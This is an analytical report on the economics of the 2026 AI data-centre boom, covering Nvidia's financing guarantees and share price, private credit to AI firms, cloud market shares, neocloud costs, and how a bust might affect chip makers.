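Nvidia argues that its financial support removes bottlenecks, because land, power and buildings are slow to secure and a guarantee lets a customer with real demand get them sooner. On the November earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress said suppliers might need capital to expand faster, and that Nvidia examines a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance a data centre. She also estimated that the leading model developers would provide about 15% of data centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. If that estimate counts only their own purchases, it leaves out the chips that cloud companies buy to serve them.

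The guarantees have cost Nvidia nothing so far. Ward (2026), in *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, stresses that $118 billion is a ceiling that takes effect gradually, not a debt. It is also less than Nvidia's net income over its last two quarters. But Nvidia earned that income during a boom, and the guarantees would come due in a bust. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slowdown would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes. Lucent and other telecommunications suppliers faced a similar problem after 2000, when customers they had lent to went bankrupt.

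The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to a Reuters report of 20 November that cited two people briefed on the inquiry (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC*). The Wall Street Journal described a civil investigation into whether the company's disclosures misled investors (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*).

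None of these reports links the inquiry to circular financing. Nvidia changed how it assigns revenue to regions, from customers' billing addresses to their headquarters, but nobody has shown that the inquiry concerns this change either. Funding a customer is legal if the company discloses it properly, and much of what outsiders know about the Ohio deal comes from Nvidia's own filing.

### How share prices react to spending plans

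Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how much the share would have moved with the wider market that day and attribute the rest of its movement to the news. In 1985, John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that industrial companies' shares generally rose when they announced larger capital budgets and fell when they announced cuts. Investors seemed to trust managers to choose profitable projects. In 1986, Michael Jensen noted that the pattern was reversed in the oil industry, where shares fell when companies announced more exploration. He saw this as a sign that oil companies were drilling more than was profitable.

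Investors have had mixed reactions to AI budgets. In October 2025, Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans on the same evening. The next day Alphabet's shares rose and Meta's fell about 11%. This may be because Alphabet has cloud customers who pay for its computing, while Meta had to earn the money back through its own products. But Meta also reported a tax charge of about $16 billion along with its spending plans, which may have contributed to the fall.

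Amazon's shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading when it reported results in October 2026. In a Chinese report, 陆 blamed the company's capital spending, whereas D'Innocenzio emphasised disappointing results and a cautious outlook. A company announces its budget together with its sales, profit and forecast, so one price move cannot show how investors judged the budget. Comparing many announcements, with separate estimates of how far each figure differed from analysts' expectations, would give better evidence.

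### Nvidia's shares in November 2026

By 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, the longest run since the 2008 financial crisis. They lost 44%, or $2.5 trillion, over that period, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an automated news summary that cites CNBC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | The run of weekly falls begins | Worth about $5.7 trillion, implied by the later fall |
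| 11–12 November | Huang resigns | Already falling |
| 17–18 November | Revenue of $115.8 billion beats the $109 billion analysts expected | Worth $3.7 trillion on 18 November |
| 20 November | Reuters reports the SEC's accounting inquiry | Down about 13% in a day, to about $3.05 trillion |
| 23 November | The board reinstates Huang | Up about 34% by midday |

The 13% fall in Nvidia's shares came three days after the results, on the day of the Reuters report, although AiSeek presents it as a reaction to the results. The Nasdaq also fell more than 4.5% that day, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*. If Nvidia's shares normally move one and a half times as much as the index, the market accounts for about seven percentage points of the fall, leaving about six for company news, including the inquiry and the continuing dispute over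 Huang.

The rise in the share price after Huang's reinstatement gives the best estimate of how much his absence lowered it. A 34% rise from the low would leave the shares about 25% below their early-October level, so his return recovered roughly two-fifths of the loss. The rest of the loss probably has other causes, since the shares began falling more than a month before he left. Rents for some Nvidia chips also peaked in October, which fits a growing worry about supply.

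This split is only approximate. The board said it had consulted senior US government officials, so some of the rise may reflect relief that Nvidia would avoid a conflict with Washington. But prominent technology executives had been campaigning for Huang's return, and investors may have expected it before the announcement, in which case the 34% understates his effect.

Huang's influence is also hard to separate from circular financing. According to Nolan, some investors feared that without him, Nvidia's investments and its support for other AI companies would weaken or collapse. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements with Huang. If investors believed this, part of the value they placed on Huang came from his deals.

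### Debt

*Financing the AI boom* found in January 2026 that share prices had risen far more than lenders' expectations seemed to justify. It used data on private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. These funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all their direct lending, up from less than 1%. On average, they charged AI borrowers 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate and other borrowers 6.1. Lenders therefore considered AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders paid prices that implied exceptional profits. The bulletin concludes that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future cash flows.

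Uncertainty alone would not resolve the puzzle. If a company owes $40 billion and is equally likely to be worth $300 billion or $20 billion, its shares are worth about $130 billion, because shareholders keep everything above the debt. But its lenders have an even chance of losing half their money, so they should charge far more than average. A better objection is that the stock and private loan markets cover different companies. The average private loan to an AI borrower was $169 million, and the borrowers include many data and cloud businesses that are much smaller than the companies whose shares had soared.

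Some lenders have since become more cautious. CoreWeave's bond buyers, for example, now want at least 15%. Lenders to neoclouds rely on the chips, the contracts with tenants, and the tenants' ability to pay, all of which can weaken together. Debt magnifies the effect on shares. If a neocloud has $10 billion of assets and $8 billion of debt, a 10% fall in the value of its assets cuts shareholders' equity from $2 billion to $1 billion. Refinancing the debt at 15% instead of 7% would raise its annual interest from $560 million to $1.2 billion.

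In January, AI loans made up only about 5% of a typical private credit fund, though a few funds may have had much more at stake. Most funds also lock in investors' money for years, which protects them from sudden withdrawals. But by June, some funds with AI borrowers had to sell assets to repay investors who wanted their money back, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning*, which covers the BIS annual report.

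The BIS bulletin compared AI with earlier investment booms and estimated that US economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when those booms ended. It described the AI boom as modest, at about 1% of US output, half the size of the dotcom boom. The 1% figure used data up to mid-2025, before the largest buyers' budgets doubled.

The Bank of England gave a stronger warning in late November 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, about two-fifths of the $755 billion forecast for the five biggest spenders. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and still considered share prices stretched on some measures, despite recent falls. Its concern about opacity applies to guarantees and off-balance-sheet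 leases, because a lender may not know how many other lenders rely on the same guarantor.

### What a valuation can show about overcapacity

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* divides the price of a share into its fundamental value, which is the expected cash discounted for time and risk, and a bubble, which people pay for only because they expect to sell at a higher price. The two parts can't be observed separately, so an analyst has to estimate the fundamental value, and small errors in that estimate can look like a bubble. With a required return of 10%, a company growing at 5% is worth 20 times its profit, and one growing at 6% is worth 25 times. An analyst who underestimated growth by that one percentage point would conclude that the shares were 25% overpriced.

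Any test for a bubble is also a test of the analyst's model, a difficulty economists call the joint hypothesis problem. Past price rises do not settle whether there is a bubble either. The paper cites 2019 research that found a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not reliably lower the average return.

Even a perfect estimate of a company's fundamental value would not show whether there are too many data centres. A chip supplier profits even from chips that its customers should never have bought, so chip companies can have high valuations when there is overcapacity. A cloud company's share price also includes the gains from taking customers from a rival, and excludes the benefit users get beyond the price they pay.

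A low valuation is just as ambiguous. On 20 November, Nvidia's shares cost about 9.3 times its projected earnings, according to AiSeek. At that price, investors could earn more than 10% a year if profit stayed at the projected level forever. They must have expected profit to fall, doubted the projections or wanted a very high return for the risk. Shares in companies with volatile sales often look cheapest relative to earnings just before profits drop.

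Comparing companies' valuations is more informative than looking at one share price. A glut of AI chips would also hurt AMD, which was trading at about 29 times projected earnings. Investors may have expected AMD to grow faster from a smaller base, but if they had mainly feared a glut, they would probably not have paid three times as much for a dollar of AMD's profit as for a dollar of Nvidia's. The gap suggests that a large part of Nvidia's fall came from doubts about Nvidia itself. Fear of overcapacity should lower the shares of Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the neoclouds together, with smaller falls at the hyperscalers, which can stop buying.

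## How does the spending change competition among cloud and chip providers?

The cloud market has become slightly less concentrated during the spending boom. Customers paid $168 billion for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to estimates by the research firm Synergy in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39%, too slowly to keep its share, while Google's doubled.

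The table lists Synergy's market shares alongside each company's latest quarterly revenue. The figures for CoreWeave and Nebius come from 中财网's *NEOCLOUD业绩暴增 算力租赁订单规模持续扩张* (2026) and cover the second quarter. Google's and Oracle's revenue includes business software that Synergy leaves out of its market.

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Latest quarterly revenue | Growth over a year |
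|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google | 13% | 16% | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | $11.6 billion | 62% |
| CoreWeave | not listed | 2% | $2.6 billion | 112% |
| Nebius | not listed | not listed | $0.6 billion | 454% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 63% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Their combined share has since fallen back to about 61%. The five largest providers, including Alibaba, contributed 1,435 points to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) in 2025 and 1,325 in 2026, and smaller providers add only a few dozen. The total is below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market and far below the 4,900 or more points that Nvidia alone contributes to the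 HHI among chip designers.

These shares cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Synergy also counts Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market. That is about $3.4 billion, a fifth of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, so Synergy must include only some of what Anthropic sells. Synergy may also count some money twice, because Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing.

CoreWeave's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $1.5 billion in the second quarter, 59% of revenue. Neoclouds prefer this measure, which makes their profits look high because it excludes depreciation and interest, the main costs of a company that buys chips with borrowed money. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, reports the research firm GlobalData's view that neoclouds spend far more cash than they bring in. CoreWeave has a $104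 billion order backlog, but it must first borrow and build to deliver on it.

### Developers that rent from several clouds

The largest AI developers spread their work over many providers. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds, on top of its contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. OpenAI has agreed to buy computing worth about $300 billion from Oracle and $38 billion from Amazon, in addition to its contracts with Microsoft.

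Developers buy from several providers partly because no single one can supply enough. This also gives them an alternative when they negotiate, and protects them if one provider fails or builds late.

Long contracts limit this freedom, but less when demand is growing. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 megawatts, 800 of them under contracts with years left to run. If it needs 1,500 megawatts next year, providers can compete for 700. If its needs stay the same, they can compete for only 200. A neocloud can therefore win large customers easily during a boom, but a slowdown would favour the providers that already hold the contracts.

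Investment stakes also tie cloud companies to AI developers. A cloud company that owns part of a developer gains when the developer succeeds, so it has a reason to offer that developer scarce chips before others. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025) described an industry of coalitions, with Microsoft tied to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and had once been its exclusive cloud provider. The contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have signed since then suggest that a stake secures a large share of a developer's work but seldom all of it.

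Smaller customers may care more about service. *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity* (Stevens, 2026) reports that CoreWeave customers such as LlamaIndex now value response times, openness and the ability to get many chips at short notice more than basic chip supply. A provider can offer chips at short notice only if it keeps some spare.

### How plentiful capacity could help smaller companies

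When chips are scarce, companies that rent them are at a disadvantage to companies that own them. In early December 2026 a B200 rented for at least $6.62 an hour, but an owner needed only about $2.64 an hour over five years to cover its costs. A startup that rents chips by the hour to run an open-weight model pays 2.5 times as much for computing as a competitor that owns them. If new supply pushed rents down to $2.64, the two would pay the same for computing, and the startup could compete on service or specialise in one industry.

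Customers would also find it easier to leave. Many providers accept OpenAI's request format, so a customer can often switch models without rewriting much code. Developers on OpenRouter already switch often. Large companies switch more slowly because they have to repeat security checks, retrain staff and wait for contracts to end.

Cheap computing does not guarantee these smaller companies much income. In late May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter from 11% of the tokens, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. Its revenue per token was almost six times its competitors' average. The large clouds also sell open-weight models, so a startup that runs one competes with Amazon and Microsoft on price.

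None of this can happen while capacity is scarce. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that shortages of memory, packaging and power delay the point at which buyers have a real choice and the industry finds out whether it has built too much.

### How cheap capital could leave only a few providers

Elon Musk expects most neoclouds to disappear. In October 2026 he wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds (Woollacott, 2026, *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*). His company SpaceX had just raised $40 billion of debt for Nvidia chips, which he attributed to its income from satellites and rocket launches.

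SpaceX competes with the neoclouds, so Musk gains if their customers and lenders lose confidence. His claim also seems too strong, since CoreWeave's bond buyers will still lend at 15% or more. But expensive credit does put neoclouds at a disadvantage. For a $50,000 chip that customers rent 70% of the time for five years, a company with a 5% cost of capital needs to charge $2.37 an hour, while one with a 15% cost of capital needs to charge $2.92, or 23% more.

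Cheaper chips make an even larger difference than cheaper capital. If a company with a 5% cost of capital pays $25,000 for an in-house chip that does the same work, it needs to earn only $1.43 an hour from it. Google and Amazon have both cheaper chips and cheaper capital, while a neocloud usually has neither.

Early delivery also matters. If rents fall 30% a year, a provider that receives a chip six months after its rival earns about 16% less from it over the same number of years. Large buyers can order further ahead, which puts them nearer the front of the queue.

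Nvidia has a strong interest in preventing this outcome. About 44% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to October came from customers other than hyperscalers, and those customers have no chips of their own to use instead. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* examines how many neoclouds the market and Nvidia can support. Nvidia's guarantees and rental promises keep more cloud providers in business than lenders alone would, though GlobalData warns that they would also spread losses in a slump.

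The research firm Gartner expects neoclouds to win 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030 (Gibson, *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market*, 2026). It also expects more than 80% of them to lose their independence by then (EconoTimes, *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue*, 2026). These forecasts could both be right if a few large neoclouds survive. A 20% share would be $53 billion of revenue a year. CoreWeave alone would reach $46 billion by mid-2028 if it kept growing at its current rate, which suggests that either its growth will slow sharply or the market will be larger than Gartner expects.

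### Pricing to keep entrants out

A company that has already paid for its chips can profit at prices that would lose a newcomer money. *Memory Scarcity* measures this gap in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) that a chip reads from its memory. The unit suits inference because memory speed often limits how fast inference runs.

The study estimates that a new Blackwell chip costs $2.75 an hour, including its purchase price spread over four years, and reads about 15.8 petabytes an hour, which works out to 17.4 cents per petabyte. An old H100 whose owner has already written off the purchase costs 32 cents an hour to run and reads 6 petabytes an hour, or 5.4 cents per petabyte. A newcomer buying Blackwell chips therefore has a cost per petabyte 3.2 times as high as the H100 owner's.

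If owners of old chips charged 12 cents per petabyte, they would earn about 40 cents an hour on each H100, while the newcomer would lose 85 cents an hour on each new chip. A company that foresaw this would not enter the market. This strategy would probably be legal in the US, where courts generally treat a low price as predatory only if it is below the seller's own cost.

The gap narrows to about twofold in 2027, when Vera Rubin chips arrive in volume, then widens to threefold or more by 2029 as today's Blackwell chips become the cheap old fleet. The advantage would pass between groups of established owners without reaching newcomers.

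This strategy works only if the old chips can serve most of the market. When customers need more than those chips can supply, the price has to rise enough to justify buying new ones. If the number of chips doubles every year, those over four years old make up about 6% of the total. If the number grows 15% a year, they make up about 57%. Owners of old chips could therefore block newcomers when the market grows slowly, but would struggle to do so when it grows quickly.

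Prices in 2026 fit this objection. In late November an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, about nine times the running cost in the study, so owners were charging as much as buyers would pay. Strong demand also shortens the time old chips stay in use, because by the study's calculation an owner with limited electricity earns more by replacing an H100 once the price passes about 11 cents per petabyte. Where many companies own old chips, each would also prefer that the others give up income to deter entry.

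The author, Satoshi Matsuoka, gives a 25% probability, which he describes as subjective, to a market in which established owners set prices this way. He wrote the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude and review comments from ChatGPT, and the paper analyses the companies behind both. The cost calculation is easy to check and holds up, but the prediction about how owners will behave is only one scenario.

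### Would a bust give newcomers cheap chips?

After the telecommunications boom ended in 2001, buyers could get networks for very little. By estimates at the time, 5% or less of US long-distance fibre was in use. The network specialist William Norton estimated that the price of internet transit, which connects a network to the rest of the internet, fell from about $675 a month per megabit per second in 2000 to $120 in 2003.

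Global Crossing had listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million, which valued all of it at less than 2% of those assets. In 2004 VSNL, part of India's Tata group, agreed to pay $130 million for Tyco's undersea cable network, which had cost Tyco billions. Both buyers were large and had money to spend, but they were new to the routes they bought.

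Kshirsagar and Chen argue that an AI bust would not create such an opening for newcomers. Fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that AI chips last about three years. They argue that by the time the chips' owners run into financial trouble, new chips will be four to five times as good and the old ones will be useless to a newcomer.

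Much of the surplus would be younger than that, because companies that grow quickly have mostly new equipment when they fail. If the bust came at the end of 2027 and JPMorgan's shipment forecast was right, about 80% of the chips shipped since the start of 2025 would be less than two years old.

Whether an old chip is worth buying also depends on its price. Suppose a new chip costs $50,000 and lasts five years, an old one has three years left, and each costs $3,000 a year to run. The table shows the most a newcomer should pay for the old chip, ignoring interest.

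| Work done by the new chip, compared with the old one | Highest price worth paying for the old chip |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | $17,000 |
| 2 times | $10,500 |
| 2.6 times | $6,000 |
| 4 times | $750 |

Kshirsagar and Chen assume a fourfold gap between the old chip and the new one, which makes the old chip almost worthless, so their conclusion follows from their numbers. But based on the memory speeds in Matsuoka's study, the gap between an H100 and the latest Blackwell chip is about 2.6-fold. At that gap, a newcomer could use an H100, which once cost around $30,000, if it paid no more than $6,000 for it. Customers were still renting the even older A100 in 2026.

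A bust could make new chips cheaper as well as used ones. If Nvidia cut its prices, a company that entered the market afterwards could buy new chips for less than established owners had paid.

Low chip prices alone do not favour newcomers, since established companies can buy the same chips. A newcomer gains only if it has cash when established companies do not, as the Asian telecommunications companies did. Kshirsagar and Chen add that customers who have built their work around Microsoft or Amazon would stay there anyway. They thought this lock-in would decide the market because models were no longer improving much. But models kept improving quickly in 2026, which gives customers a stronger reason to switch.

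### What outlasts the chips

The nearest equivalent to buried fibre is a building with a power connection. A new owner can replace the chips inside, just as the buyers of fibre replaced the equipment at its ends. Kshirsagar and Chen cite a McKinsey estimate that about 40% of AI infrastructure spending goes on power, cooling and construction.

Some AI cloud companies, such as IREN and Core Scientific, began by mining bitcoin and later used their powered sites for AI chips. In 2025 CoreWeave offered about $9 billion for Core Scientific, from which it leases data centres, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal.

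A cancelled project in England shows why these connections are valuable. Microsoft had agreed to rent computing at a site Nscale planned in Loughton, with 23,040 Nvidia chips and 50 megawatts of power. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 after grid officials said they could not supply enough power until the 2030s, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. Microsoft's other contracts with Nscale continue, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of falling demand. If the chips ran 70% of the time and each earned 50 cents an hour above all other costs, each year of delay would cost about $70 million.

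Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, therefore expects lenders to recover most of their money from powered sites, and companies with strong credit to buy those sites at a discount. The sites would lose value in a bust because fewer companies would need their power, and older buildings may need new cooling before they can hold the latest racks.

A neocloud's customers might hardly notice a sale. An expert in Kulp (2026), *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, expects the equipment to keep running under a new owner, probably at a new price.

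Other companies have changed their business without failing. Elon Musk's xAI built its data centres to train its own models, but it now belongs to SpaceX, which rents much of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Meta is also preparing to sell computing. Matsuoka interprets both moves partly as a sign that the owners need less computing than they expected. High rents in 2026 are a simpler possible explanation, since a company might rent out chips it could use itself if tenants paid enough.

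### What a slowdown would do to chip makers

Customers would drop some orders sooner than others. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was only a letter of intent, and it stalled in February 2026. OpenAI's agreement with AMD, worth about $90 billion, covers several years, so OpenAI could delay the later stages. Nvidia has long warned investors that customers can cancel or postpone purchase orders at short notice. Customers are least likely to cancel orders they have paid for in advance.

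Nvidia's own orders to its suppliers are harder to cancel. If sales halved, its $390 billion of commitments would cover more than five years of production, and Nvidia would have to accept parts it could not use, pay to cancel orders or persuade suppliers to wait.

If hyperscalers with their own chips needed fewer chips overall, they would probably cut purchases of merchant chips first. Suppose a company buys 50,000 custom chips and 100,000 of Nvidia's each year, then needs only 80,000 in total. If its own chips cost less and do the same work, it keeps buying all 50,000 and buys 30,000 from Nvidia. Its total purchases fall by 47%, but Nvidia's sales to it fall by 70%. Nvidia's sales would fall less where cloud customers insist on its chips.

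Small custom chip projects are more vulnerable because they spread fixed design costs over fewer chips. A $500 million design adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip if 100,000 are made, but $25,000 if only 20,000 are made. Matsuoka estimates that a custom chip saves its owner 20–35% of the price of a comparable merchant chip, so a fall in volume could wipe out the saving. He also estimates that a newcomer with its own chip and data centre has a 41% chance of losing money, rising to 80% in a crash.

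If spending slumps, Nvidia could cut its prices. Suppose it sells a chip that costs $10,000 to make for $40,000, and AMD sells a comparable one that costs $12,000 to make for $25,000. If Nvidia cuts its price to $25,000, AMD has to charge about $15,600 to stay the same percentage below Nvidia's price. Nvidia still earns $15,000 on each chip, while AMD earns $3,600. A slump could therefore shrink Nvidia's sales and profit while strengthening its position against AMD.

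AMD also depends heavily on one customer. SiliconANGLE reported in August that AMD's data centre revenue, which includes ordinary server processors, was $5.8 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, the OpenAI agreement is worth almost four years of data centre sales.

Broadcom had $10.8 billion of AI chip revenue in its latest quarter at that time and expects more than $100 billion in 2027, which would require its average quarterly sales to more than double. It has few customers, so losing one large project would hurt its sales. Google's TPU orders are probably the safest part of Broadcom's business, since Google uses the chips in its own products and can keep buying them while it buys fewer chips from Nvidia.

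Memory makers would feel a slowdown later, because Nvidia has promised to buy much of their output. But their new factories will start volume production in 2027 and 2028, and they would need other buyers if Nvidia renegotiated. They could move production back to ordinary memory for phones and computers. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so each wafer they switched would yield about three times as many bits, pushing down ordinary memory prices too.
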